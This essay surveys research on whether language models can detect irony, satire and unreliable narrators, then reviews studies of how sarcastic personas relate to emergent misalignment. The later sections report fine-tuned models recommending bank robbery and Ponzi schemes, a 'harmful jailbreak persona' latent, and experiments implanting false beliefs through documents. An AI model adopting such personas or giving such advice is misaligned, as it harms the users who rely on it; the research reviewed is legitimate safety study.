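Even perfect irony detection would not show what a writer meant. Yi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite ironic texts plainly, and compared the results with what the writers said they had meant. One had written, "I think my husband has lost the ability to find the kitchen." She meant that she knew he was busy but would like a cup of tea. GPT-3.5 wrote that her husband seemed to have trouble locating the kitchen. Another writer had told someone that their team played well, meaning that she was sorry the team hadn't won. GPT-3.5 reversed the remark and wrote that the team had played poorly. Yi and colleagues list this as a misunderstanding, since it turned sympathy into criticism. Reversing the remark about the husband would also have missed the point, because the writer never doubted that he could find the kitchen.

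Yi and colleagues scored these rewrites by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists were. Many scores were between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. A high score does not guarantee that two sentences mean the same thing, because a sentence and its opposite may share nearly all their words and get similar lists. The rewrites were also consistently closer to the original wording than to the intended meaning, which Yi and colleagues took as a sign that the model relied heavily on the literal text.

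In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions with no single right answer, such as how sarcastic, positive or concerning each sentence was. One of the sarcastic sentences was "Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?" They compared the average ratings that people and models gave to each category of sentences. They also checked whether pairs of sentences that people rated alike were rated alike by the model, which shows whether the model groups sentences as people do.

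On the second comparison, the correlation with people for sarcastic sentences was close to zero for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, with one version of the prompt, compared with 0.59 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.71 for Gemma 4 31B. Bollepally and colleagues concluded that model size made no consistent difference across all their categories, but the newer and slightly larger Gemma did better on sarcasm. None of the models agreed with people as closely as two randomly chosen groups of students agreed with each other. The sentences came without context, so the study shows how models react to sarcastic wording, not whether they can work out a speaker's opinion.

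Gemma 4 is the most recent model in any of these studies, and most of the other studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. The scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Newer models may also have seen the older datasets during training, so a higher score could partly reflect memorization.

A more lasting limitation is that the texts are short. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, average lengths ranged from 14 to 68 words. A tweet is too short to develop a speaker like Swift's economist, and labeling the whole of "A Modest Proposal" ironic would be correct but wouldn't show which of the economist's statements Swift meant. Huck Finn's decision to go to hell is an even harder case, because Huck is sincere and a good sarcasm detector should not flag what he says.

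None of these tests measures whether a model can tell what the author values, although iSarcasm contains much of the material needed to test this. Researchers could show a model the tweet about the book signing and ask what the person tweeting thought the writer had done wrong. They would have to include some account of what happened at the signing, because nobody could work that out from the tweet alone. Researchers have come closer to this kind of question with longer works, by asking models to explain satires and, with the dataset TUNA, to judge whether narrators are reliable.

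## Tests of language models on satire and unreliable narrators

A model that reads a memoir or a short story for values has to judge whether the narrator is reliable. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier attempt to automate this, so for *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* they built TUNA ("Texts with Unreliable Narrators"), a dataset of 817 first-person texts in English. Of these, 499 are excerpts from fiction on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books. The others are 106 blog posts, 100 hotel reviews and 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

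Ten annotators who had or were studying for degrees in English literature labelled the texts. At least two annotators read each text, each spending about five minutes on it, and they discussed any labels they disagreed on. The work took an estimated 172 hours in total.

### What the annotators looked for

The labels come from Per Krogh Hansen's classification of unreliable narrators, and the annotators made three separate decisions about each text.

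The first was whether the narrator has "verbal tics", such as hedging ("I think", "maybe"), digressing, sounding defensive or admitting to a poor memory. The second was whether another point of view counts against the narrator, either because another character contradicts him or because he describes an unreliable younger self and shows no sign of having changed. The third was whether he fits one of the four types William Riggan described in a study of first-person narrators. The examples in this table are from the prompts Brei and colleagues gave the models.

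| Type | Defining trait | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naïf | Does not understand the wrongs around him | Huckleberry Finn |
| Madman | Is highly emotional and feels persecuted | The clerk in Gogol's "Diary of a Madman" |
| Pícaro | Is a rogue who schemes to get ahead and justifies it cleverly | Moll Flanders |
| Clown | Reinterprets events, often from behind a comic mask | Tristram Shandy |

Brei and colleagues tested six language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. They scored the models with macro F1, which averages the F-scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The table shows the best average across the four kinds of text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column, calculated from the number of texts with each label, is roughly what a program would score by guessing at random.

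| Question | Best model and method | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics? | Llama 3.3 70B, shown one example of each answer | 64 | 47 |
| Contradicted? | Phi-3 medium, trained on the fiction | 36 | 26 |
| Which type? | Llama 3.3 70B, shown one example of each answer | 31 | 18 |

Many other results were worse. On narrator types, o3-mini scored between 15 and 17, no better than guessing, although it was the only one of the six models designed to reason before answering. Brei and colleagues asked the models to explain their mistakes and found that the models were too quick to report hedging and defensiveness. The models also expected other characters to contradict the narrator when none had, and tended to label narrators madmen for describing their feelings.

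### Hedging is not unreliability

All six models are out of date, and a newer one would probably score higher. But a high score on TUNA would not show that a model can recognise a narrator with bad values, because the labels don't measure that.

Booth considered a narrator unreliable if he departed from the implied author's norms, and a narrator who says "I think" when he is not sure may only be careful. One example of verbal tics is the opening of Charlotte Perkins Gilman's novel *Herland*, whose narrator regrets that he has lost his notes and must write from memory. The annotators found verbal tics in 488 of the 817 texts, including 97 of the 112 Reddit posts. The invented headmaster who thought it kind to beat boys for complaining of the cold would pass a check for verbal tics, because he has no doubts. Swift's economist might fail it for using phrases like "I think it is agreed by all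 parties", but not for his views on infants.

Some of the other labels are just as far from Booth's meaning. Two were given to hotel guests who may well have been right in their complaints. One complained about weak coffee and a hard mattress, and the annotators counted him as contradicted because a friend had recommended the hotel. The other warned that the "free breakfast" was a cup of coffee and a biscuit or two, and the annotators labeled him a pícaro, partly because one of them thought his quotation marks were clever.

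TUNA also leaves out the part of Hansen's scheme that matters most for values, clashes between the narrator's account and what the reader knows from outside the text. Annotators had to use only information from the narrative. This makes the labels more consistent, and pairs of annotators agreed well, with kappa scores (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.71 to 0.75. But it also excludes the moral knowledge a reader needs to recognize that a bigoted narrator is unreliable when his account is internally consistent.

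The prompt's example of a naïf is an excerpt in which Huck has just protected Jim and says he knows he has done wrong. The annotator wrote that Huck "appears to have made a mistake" and does not understand his surroundings. A model could learn from this to label Huck correctly as a naïf and still treat protecting Jim as his mistake.

The texts are also short. The average excerpt from fiction has 194 tokens (words or pieces of words), about half a page, and the longest text of any kind has 1,050. In *The Remains of the Day*, a reader has to compare remarks that are chapters apart. Brei and colleagues recommend that others try whole stories and books.

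### Explaining satirical news

In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) came much closer to asking what an author values. They collected 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical site, and had models identify what each article satirised and explain how. They treated the deadpan reporter who narrates each article as an unreliable narrator.

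One prompt simply asked for a straightforward explanation. The other described unreliable narrators and the four types, and asked the model to state

1. which of the types best fits the narrator, with reasons;
2. what the article claims if a reader takes it literally;
3. what opinion its implied author holds; and
4. how the difference between the two makes the article satirical.

The models could search the web up to four times before answering, because Australian satire often depends on local politicians and slang. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then marked the answers.

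In one *Betoota* headline, corporations covered in rainbows every year were "not keen to bail out Mardi Gras", the Sydney gay and lesbian festival. With the narrator prompt, a model produced almost exactly the entry that a program collecting values should make. In its answer, the article presents a simple failure of corporate sponsorship, while the implied author is attacking companies that use the rainbow for profit without supporting the people it represents.

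Most answers from the small models were worse. The table gives average marks out of 5 for the *Betoota* articles with the narrator prompt. The two GPT-5.6 models read 100 articles each, and the others up to 500.

| Model | Satire target | Surface account | Implied author's belief | Overall explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.93 | 3.37 | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | 3.94 | 3.55 | 3.02 |
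| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 3.80 | 3.16 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.97 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.14 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.00 |

The small models were worst at naming the target, and about half of their answers got the lowest possible mark. They often repeated an article's invented events as fact. One article in *The Onion* reported that a man called Billy Crenshaw reached the bottom of an ice cream carton just as he was hitting his stride. When asked what real event, person or phenomenon this referred to, a small model answered Billy Crenshaw and his ice cream. According to the judge, the joke was to describe overeating in the language of sport. In another case, a model gave a fictional girlfriend 38,000 Instagram followers and a career in recruitment.

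An answer could name the wrong target and still explain the satire correctly. The girlfriend had looked up from her phone to announce that she would read 20 books this year, and the same answer correctly explained that the author expected her to change nothing. It scored 1 for the target and 5 for the explanation. The target score partly measures knowledge of current affairs, because the prompt asked for the names, dates and events behind an article. A model can lack that knowledge and still understand what the author disapproves of.

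### How much the high marks prove

With the same prompts and judge, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did so much better than the small models that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to say how well they understood the articles.

Both prompts described the task as analysing satire, so the models did not have to take Booth's first step, rejecting the literal meaning. A program reading through a library would not be told which texts were satirical, and the tests on short texts suggest that weaker models often make mistakes at this step, both by missing irony and by finding it in sincere writing.

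The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was given only the article and the explanation, with no correct answer for comparison, so a mark of 4.94 for the implied author's belief means that one model rated another model's account as convincing. Nobody asked the writers at *The Betoota Advocate* what they had meant. The structured answers were also longer and used terms from the marking scheme, which may have raised their marks.

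Gupta and colleagues compared the judge's marks on 50 answers with those of three people, who were the researchers themselves. All the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, so no person checked the judge's marks for the strongest models. The table shows how well the three people agreed with one another (1 is perfect agreement and 0 or less is none) and how closely their average followed the judge's marks.

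| What they marked | Agreement among the three people | Correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Satire target | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Implied author's belief | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Overall explanation | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Narrator type | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Surface account | −0.11 | 0.30 |

The judge was stricter than the people on every item, so there is no sign that it was too generous. But three researchers who designed the task could not agree on whether a model had described the surface of an article correctly, so small differences in that mark mean very little.

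The narrator prompt improved the small models' explanations on both sites, but Booth's theory may not be the reason. A further experiment kept the four steps but removed all the narratological terms, so the third step became a question about "what the writer actually believes". This plainer prompt beat the narrator prompt in seven of eight comparisons. Apparently the models benefited from answering the question in parts. This helps anyone building a program to extract values, since asking a model what a writer believes is easier than teaching it narratology.

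The narrator types were the least useful part. Llama labelled 354 of the 500 *Betoota* narrators as naïfs, while Mistral, given the same articles, labelled 295 of 496 as madmen. Each model's most common label was the same for *The Onion*. A deadpan news reporter probably doesn't fit any of Riggan's types, and each model seems to have defaulted to one of them.

### Satirical images

*YesBut* (Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tests models that can read pictures on 2,547 images, 1,084 of them satirical. Each satirical image shows a normal scene and another that conflicts with it. In an invented example, the first half might show a woman proudly buying a reusable shopping bag, and the second half her cupboard with two hundred of them inside. The models had to say whether an image was satirical, explain why, and choose the missing half of an image from two options. Models of 2024 did poorly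 on all three tasks without training on the dataset.

Newer results are better but still low. *SatireDecoder* (2025) had models work through the images in stages. On automatic measures from 0 to 1, ordinary models averaged below 0.34, and the staged method added about 4%. One of these measures, BLEU, counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct explanation in different words can score poorly. When three people judged the explanations of 100 images, the reported gains in correctness and faithfulness to the image were larger, roughly 10% to 40%. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey that covers editorial cartoons and satirical images as well as memes, describes persistent gaps across the tests it compares.

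These images are easier to understand than some satire in one way, because each picture shows both halves of the contradiction. The Mr. Biggott cartoons showed a bigot's prejudice and left readers to supply the objection, which most of the men interviewed in New York failed to do.

### Hamlet as a chatbot, and Voltaire on war

Literary scholars have recently set models harder questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language, logic and literature. The experts who wrote the questions also wrote ideal answers, and six of them marked the models' answers. Claude Fable 5 earned 72% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%. Literature was one of the weaker subjects. The 17 models averaged 35% on 40 literary questions, although that average includes several small models and two that were not trained to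 answer questions and scored almost nothing on the whole test.

One question presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot and asked models to explain what the new style did to the speech. All 17 models got zero, and none adequately explained how the rewriting changed the meaning and produced a parody. The researchers then tried ten different wordings of the question, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and 168 of the 170 answers got zero. Failure this widespread may mean that the ideal answer required something the question did not clearly ask for. Even so, the models had the whole text, and a comic mismatch between style and subject is one of Booth's five clues.

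GPT-5.6 Sol got zero for this parody and nearly full marks for explaining *The Betoota Advocate*. The news prompt identified the articles as satire and listed the steps to take, while the Hamlet question left the model to work out what mattered. The parody also has no obvious opinion behind it. A model that has learned to look for targets such as hypocritical corporations and lazy girlfriends may struggle when the joke is about style.

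Voltaire is a better test of reading for values, because he was usually attacking something. In *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026) trained models to assign subject headings to pages of his works, as a professional indexer would. The best model did reasonably well overall, with an F-score of 0.64 on his *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie*. Two Voltaire specialists then examined the errors. The models handled some articles in dialogue form, but irony was "a more intractable challenge".

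The clearest example is Voltaire's article on war, which ridicules priests who celebrate bloody victories and spend the rest of the year preaching against minor vices. Criticising the Church openly was dangerous, so Voltaire never uses the word "priest" and describes the preachers as a foreign visitor might. They declare that two famous plays are the work of the devil, and that a man who spends two hundred crowns on seafood for a day in Lent is sure of salvation. The model filed the page under "demonism" and "food", although the headings "war", "Catholic Church" and "religion" were available.

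This failure differs from value inversion because a program that used these headings to collect opinions about war would miss the page, not count Voltaire as a supporter of war. The test was also unusually restrictive. The model was of moderate size, read one page at a time and could answer only with headings from a fixed list. A stronger model that could read the whole article and was asked "What does Voltaire think of these preachers?" might have had no trouble.

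*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) recommends open questions, such as "Why is this passage ironic?", and proposes that literary scholars help write them. It also points out that a later scene can overturn the interpretation a passage seems to support. This often happens in novels with unreliable narrators, but there seems to be no published test of whether models can judge a narrator over a whole novel.

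### Recalling a satire and reading one

A language model could explain "A Modest Proposal" perfectly, including the livestock language, the list of serious remedies and Swift's anger at absentee landlords, either by working all this out from the pamphlet or by repeating explanations from its training text. That text almost certainly included encyclopedia articles, lecture notes and student essays that explain the pamphlet, so a perfect answer doesn't show which the model did.

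Recall is useful for finding out what Swift valued, because critics have studied him for nearly three hundred years. But researchers err when they treat success on a famous satire as evidence that a model can read an obscure one. Nobody has written an essay on most of the ironic passages in a library, including nearly all those in old newspapers and on internet forums, so a model has no criticism of them to recall.

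Researchers can measure how familiar a text is to a model. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. Its perplexity on a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

which is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the text becomes harder to predict. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, found that Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*. That is equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of 77% every time, which is possible only for a text that the model has largely memorised. On 25 unpublished short stories, its perplexity was between 9.2 and 21.6, equivalent to probabilities of 11% down to 5%.

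TUNA's fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, so the models had probably been trained on much of it. Recall does not seem to have helped them much, perhaps because few critics have discussed how often a narrator such as Moll Flanders hedges. It is less clear whether recall helped with the satirical news articles. The GPT-5.6 models mostly answered without searching the web, so their information about Australian politics came from their training or from the articles themselves. Some of the articles may also have been in the training text.

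Recall can also make a model's reading worse. One question in the LALA test is how Othello demonstrates his jealous suspicions in a speech where he declares that chaos will come again when he stops loving Desdemona. The speech doesn't demonstrate them, because Othello has no such suspicions at that point in the play. But *Othello* is well known as a play about jealousy, and a model that relies on that knowledge will explain the suspicions anyway. Foster and colleagues found that the models often failed to check a familiar interpretation against the words of the passage.

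The same method would work as a test for satire. A researcher could rewrite "A Modest Proposal" so that the economist recommends free school dinners, in the same style and with equally careful arithmetic. If a model still answered that the author was horrified by the economist's plan, its answer would be based on what it had learned about Swift in training rather than on the rewritten text.

Another check is to withhold the text. *SAGE* (2026), a system for having models evaluate literature, gives the model either a story or only its title and author. If a model can explain an author's irony equally well without the story, a correct explanation is no evidence that it used the text. If it does better with the story, at least some of its answer came from reading. This comparison works only with well-known texts, and it cannot show how well the model would interpret an obscure one.

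### A test with unpublished satire

The cleanest test would use satire that no model was trained on, with the writers explaining what they meant. Subbiah and colleagues did something similar with ordinary fiction. Nine experienced writers supplied 25 unpublished stories, and each judged how well GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised their own work. More than half of each model's summaries had factual errors, and the models had particular trouble with subtext and unreliable narrators. Those models are now very old, and the stories were not chosen for satire.

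A test of satire would also need sincere texts, or a model could do well by treating every text as satire. Suppose the topic is zoos, and most people approve of them. A researcher would commission four short articles, two from people who approve and two from people who do not. On each side, one author would argue sincerely and the other would impersonate an opponent. The researcher would remove the names and ask the model whether each author approves of zoos. The table shows how well three shortcuts would do.

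| Article | Believe the text | Always assume irony | Always assume the popular view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere defence of zoos | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Sincere attack on zoos | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mock defence, by an opponent | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Mock attack, by a supporter | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each strategy is right half the time, so a model could consistently beat 50% only by using evidence in the articles. The mock defence matters most because its author holds the unpopular view, so a model that expects every satirist to share the usual opinions will get it wrong. Most famous satires can't reveal this error, because nearly everyone now agrees with Swift that eating infants is wrong and with Twain that slavery was wrong.

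Testing whether a model can tell what an author approves of covers only part of what the author values. In a fuller test, before any model saw the articles, each author would write down whom the piece was aimed at and mark a list of statements as ones he or she agreed with, disagreed with or had no opinion on. For a satire, the list would include some of the invented speaker's views that the author shares, like the economist's dislike of cruelty. A model that reversed everything the speaker said would lose marks on those. Human readers should take the test too, because an author may have written a satire that nobody could understand, and a model should not lose marks for misreading it.

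A researcher would need topics with real defenders and real opponents who can write, such as zoos, homework and tipping. Infant cannibalism would not work, because nobody would write the sincere defence. The test would also have to be fairly large. With 20 articles of each kind, a model that was right 80% of the time could easily score from 60% to 95% on one kind by luck. With 100 of each kind, or 400 articles in all, its score on one kind would usually fall within about eight points of 80%.

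Cheaper ways to get material each have an important drawback. *Deceptive Humor* (Reddy, Biradar and Saumya, 2025) mentions Unfun, a dataset that pairs humorous texts with versions edited to remove the humour. The pairs are closely matched, but taking the jokes out of a satire doesn't turn it into something a sincere opponent would write. Reddy and colleagues had GPT-4o write 9,000 satirical comments in several languages, based on false news stories. Five human annotators labelled 900 of these for how satirical they were, and agreed only modestly with the machine's labels (kappa = 0.36). More importantly, the comments have no human author whom a researcher could ask about the intended meaning.

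No published study appears to have tested models on unpublished satires and matched sincere texts whose authors state their own views. *Reading Subtext* used unpublished texts and involved their authors, and the iSarcasm dataset contains tweets that their authors labelled sarcastic or sincere, but neither covers extended satire. Commissioning 400 articles for such a test would cost far more than downloading a thousand from *The Onion*. Once published, the articles would also have a short useful life, because the next generation of models could learn the answers.

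## Satire in training data and in deployed AI systems

Language models learn mostly from web text, which contains a good deal of satire. There is a fairly good argument that a model predicts satire best if it can tell the satirist from the speaker, and a model that can do this doesn't have to adopt the opinions the satire states.

Suppose that a model has read most of "A Modest Proposal" and has to predict what comes next. The economist goes on to list, and reject, the remedies that Swift really wanted. Someone who sincerely recommended eating infants would be unlikely to write that list, but a satirist might. The model's prediction averages over the two kinds of author:

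P(list) = P(sincere) × P(list | sincere) + P(satirist) × P(list | satirist).

Training penalises the model by −ln P(list) when the list appears. The table uses invented probabilities of 1% for a sincere author and 20% for a satirist.

| Model's estimate of the author | P(list) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly sincere | 1% | 4.6 |
| Equally likely to be either | 10.5% | 2.3 |
| Certainly a satirist | 20% | 1.6 |

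Training favours a model that recognises a satirist when doing so helps it predict the text. Recognition doesn't help with a passage that a sincere author and a parodist were equally likely to write, and Defoe's "The Shortest Way with the Dissenters" consists almost entirely of such passages. A model can also predict a famous satire from memory, without representing its author at all.

To predict the economist's sentences, a model must be able to produce them, so it may also learn his voice as a persona, a character it can adopt, even if it represents Swift's opinions correctly. Predicting text doesn't determine which voice the model will use when a user asks for advice, so developers try to determine that later by training it to respond as a helpful assistant. Researchers at OpenAI found sarcastic characters when they studied how this can go wrong.

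### Sarcastic personas in GPT-4o

Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure computer code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model fine-tuned on incorrect advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

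To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate x as a sum,

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of that direction in x. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Each term in the sum is a "latent", and researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can also steer the model, which means adding a multiple of d to x as the model runs and observing how its answers change.

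The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents. Wang and colleagues compared the latents' average activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 whose activations had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one, keeping the steering weak enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. From these tests they identified ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them could make the fine-tuned models behave better.

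Six of the ten had something to do with sarcasm, including three of the four strongest. The table describes those four.

| Latent | Text that activates it most | What Wang and colleagues linked it to, besides misalignment in general |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters | Illegal recommendations, in the style of a comically evil character |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | No separate effect described |
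| Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | Factual errors |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Satirical or absurd answers |

In a collection of chatbot conversations, all three sarcasm latents responded most strongly to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during its original training, including some who give terrible advice, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened these characters because they made the wrong answers easier to predict. The model then picked up the characters' other habits too.

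"A Modest Proposal" could fairly be described as "long passages of sarcastic bad advice", and a model that seriously adopted such a persona would recommend what the satirist was attacking. The misaligned answers were probably not just jokes that the researchers had taken literally, because their grader, another copy of GPT-4o, had a separate category for satirical or absurd answers and counted these as incoherent.

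The experiment links sarcastic text to misaligned behaviour inside one model, but does not show that satire caused the behaviour. Testing that would require training a similar model without satire and checking whether it showed the behaviour less often. Perhaps most deliberately bad advice on the web is meant as a joke. If so, the latent that best represents such advice would respond to sarcasm even if training on satire had not contributed to the misaligned behaviour.

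The selection method may also have favoured sarcasm. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents using models fine-tuned on obviously bad answers, many of them cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. Models fine-tuned on subtly wrong answers were slightly more misaligned on average, yet the "sarcasm in fiction" latent was much less active in them, so a model can evidently become misaligned without strong activation of that latent.

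### Sarcasm in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four smaller open-weight models. They used subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, so cartoonish answers could not explain their results. Sarcasm latents still rose in all four models, along with latents for manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

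Sarcasm was less prominent in the steering results. Of 126 latents the researchers selected as promising, 25 made a model misaligned. Steering with the strongest, which represented a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning that model on bad advice. The strongest latents in the other models represented rigid views on gender, propagandistic praise and Machiavellian strategy. These figures don't measure the effect of sarcasm.

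Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models to find the kind of text the latents might have come from. The sarcasm latents responded to blogs, opinion pieces and other documents that covered many subjects but shared irony, mockery or cynical criticism. The models seem to represent sarcasm as a style, separately from any one opinion.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned models on human-written documents that strongly activated three of the misalignment latents. The models mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned, which suggests that training on such text is not enough to make a model adopt its voice. Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 4.6%, but 32% of its answers were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini was also used to write question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with fewer than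 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0%.

Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant rather than creating a new one. On that view, a model could read Swift safely for the same reason an actor can read a villain's part. The danger would come from later training that rewarded the assistant for talking like Swift's economist. The evidence for this is indirect, because they did not choose the documents for being satirical, and a short fine-tuning run may work differently from original training. They also could not afford the direct test of adding satirical documents to a model's original training data or removing them.

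### Documents marked as false or fictional

Other fine-tuning experiments test whether a warning can stop a model from learning what a document states. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents that marked a claim as false came to treat it as true. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres. According to an article on the research, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on these documents told a user who could run the distance in 12 seconds that Sheeran would beat him "by a massive margin".

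Repeating the warning many times did not solve the problem, nor did presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source. Adding a specific correction, which named the real winner, reduced the average rate at which models affirmed six such claims to 39.9%. The problem also extended to some documents meant as warnings. If it extends to conduct in general, a model might learn bad manners from Goofus even if a note under every panel told it not to copy him.

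Clues that a document is not credible may not help much either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments with artificial documents written to implant false facts in models. Some of the documents had unfilled placeholders where names should have been. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less than making them consistent and having them state the false fact directly. This suggests that one absurd detail may not be enough to keep a model from taking a satire literally. But these methods use many documents that repeat the same claim, whereas a satire is usually a single text on a subject that other people discuss sincerely.

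Some labels may work better than others. gabeorosan reported an informal experiment on LessWrong (*gabeorosan's Shortform*) in which models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They were significantly less likely to accept the document's claims when it was attributed to a known fiction author or when a credible expert denied them. This seems to conflict with the finding that presenting documents as fiction did not help. The difference may be that models associate a real novelist's name with many other invented stories, whereas the word "fictitious" only asserts that the document is invented.

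It is also unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. A reader of the LessWrong post *Negation Neglect* asked whether a model that had memorised a novel in which Sheeran won a medal would report the win as fact if nobody online had ever denied it. This problem is more likely with an obscure satire than with a famous novel, which reviews and encyclopedias identify as fiction.

Labels can restrict bad behaviour as well as false facts, though imperfectly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems misbehave only in a special research setting, denoted by an invented marker. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the marker present and tested it without the marker. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a similar model not trained on those documents.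 Its rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%.

The method did not work reliably on a smaller model and a larger one, and prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts could bring the bad behaviour back. Instructing the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice worked at least as well. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues' labels worked better than most of the warnings about Sheeran, perhaps because the labels explained the bad behaviour, as the label "satire" explains a false post.

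None of these experiments used satire, and no published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on satirical texts and then checked whose values it picked up. A researcher could test this with an invented dispute, such as whether a fictional town should build a bridge. The researcher would fine-tune a model on mock defences of the bridge written by its opponents, then ask the model for its opinion. A model that favoured the bridge would have inverted the satirists' values, while one that opposed it would have learned them. The model might also oppose the bridge when asked directly but argue for it whenever a prompt resembled the mock defences, which would suggest that it had learned their speaker as a persona.

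### Google's advice on eating rocks

Deployed systems can also misread satire they find while answering a question. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which summarize search results, to everyone in the United States. When users asked how many rocks they should eat, an overview recommended at least one small rock a day. PC Gamer's *Those erroneous search results were just the AI doing its job* identifies the source as a satirical article from *The Onion*.

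Google explained in *AI Overviews*, a post about the errors, that hardly anybody had asked this question before and hardly any website discussed it seriously. It called this a "data void". A company that makes geological software had republished the satire on its own site. Google wrote that the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

This is a real example of a practice defended mostly in mockery, because much of what a search engine could find on eating rocks came from *The Onion*. The republished copy was also on a site that looked like an authority on rocks. A program that also used general knowledge about food could have rejected the article's advice, but Google had designed AI Overviews to show only information that top search results supported.

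Google also acknowledged that some overviews had used sarcastic or trolling posts from discussion forums, including a suggestion to stick cheese to pizza with glue. It made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and humour in overviews and on the use of ordinary users' posts where they might give misleading advice. Leaving satire out is sensible when someone wants to know what is safe to eat, but a program collecting human values would lose Swift's opinions along with the economist's if it did the same.

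### The invented disease bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania as a test, though people sometimes describe it as another joke that fooled AI. She wanted to show her students how information from the web gets into language models. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about the condition, which was supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

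The researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* described the clues she had planted. The lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser". The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and credited funding to the Sideshow Bob Foundation. One section stated that the entire paper was made up.

Chatbots nevertheless repeated the claims. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*, quotes answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots suggested allergies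 and other real conditions before bixonimania. Researchers also cited the preprints, once in a peer-reviewed journal, which made the disease look even more credible.

A satirist wants readers to see through the surface account, while a hoaxer needs them to believe it. Osmanovic Thunström's papers fall between the two. She wanted them to look credible to a program or a hurried reader, but she also made sure that anyone who read them properly would see they were fake. The papers did not state a value she opposed, so a reader who believed them would be misled about eyelids without misjudging her values.

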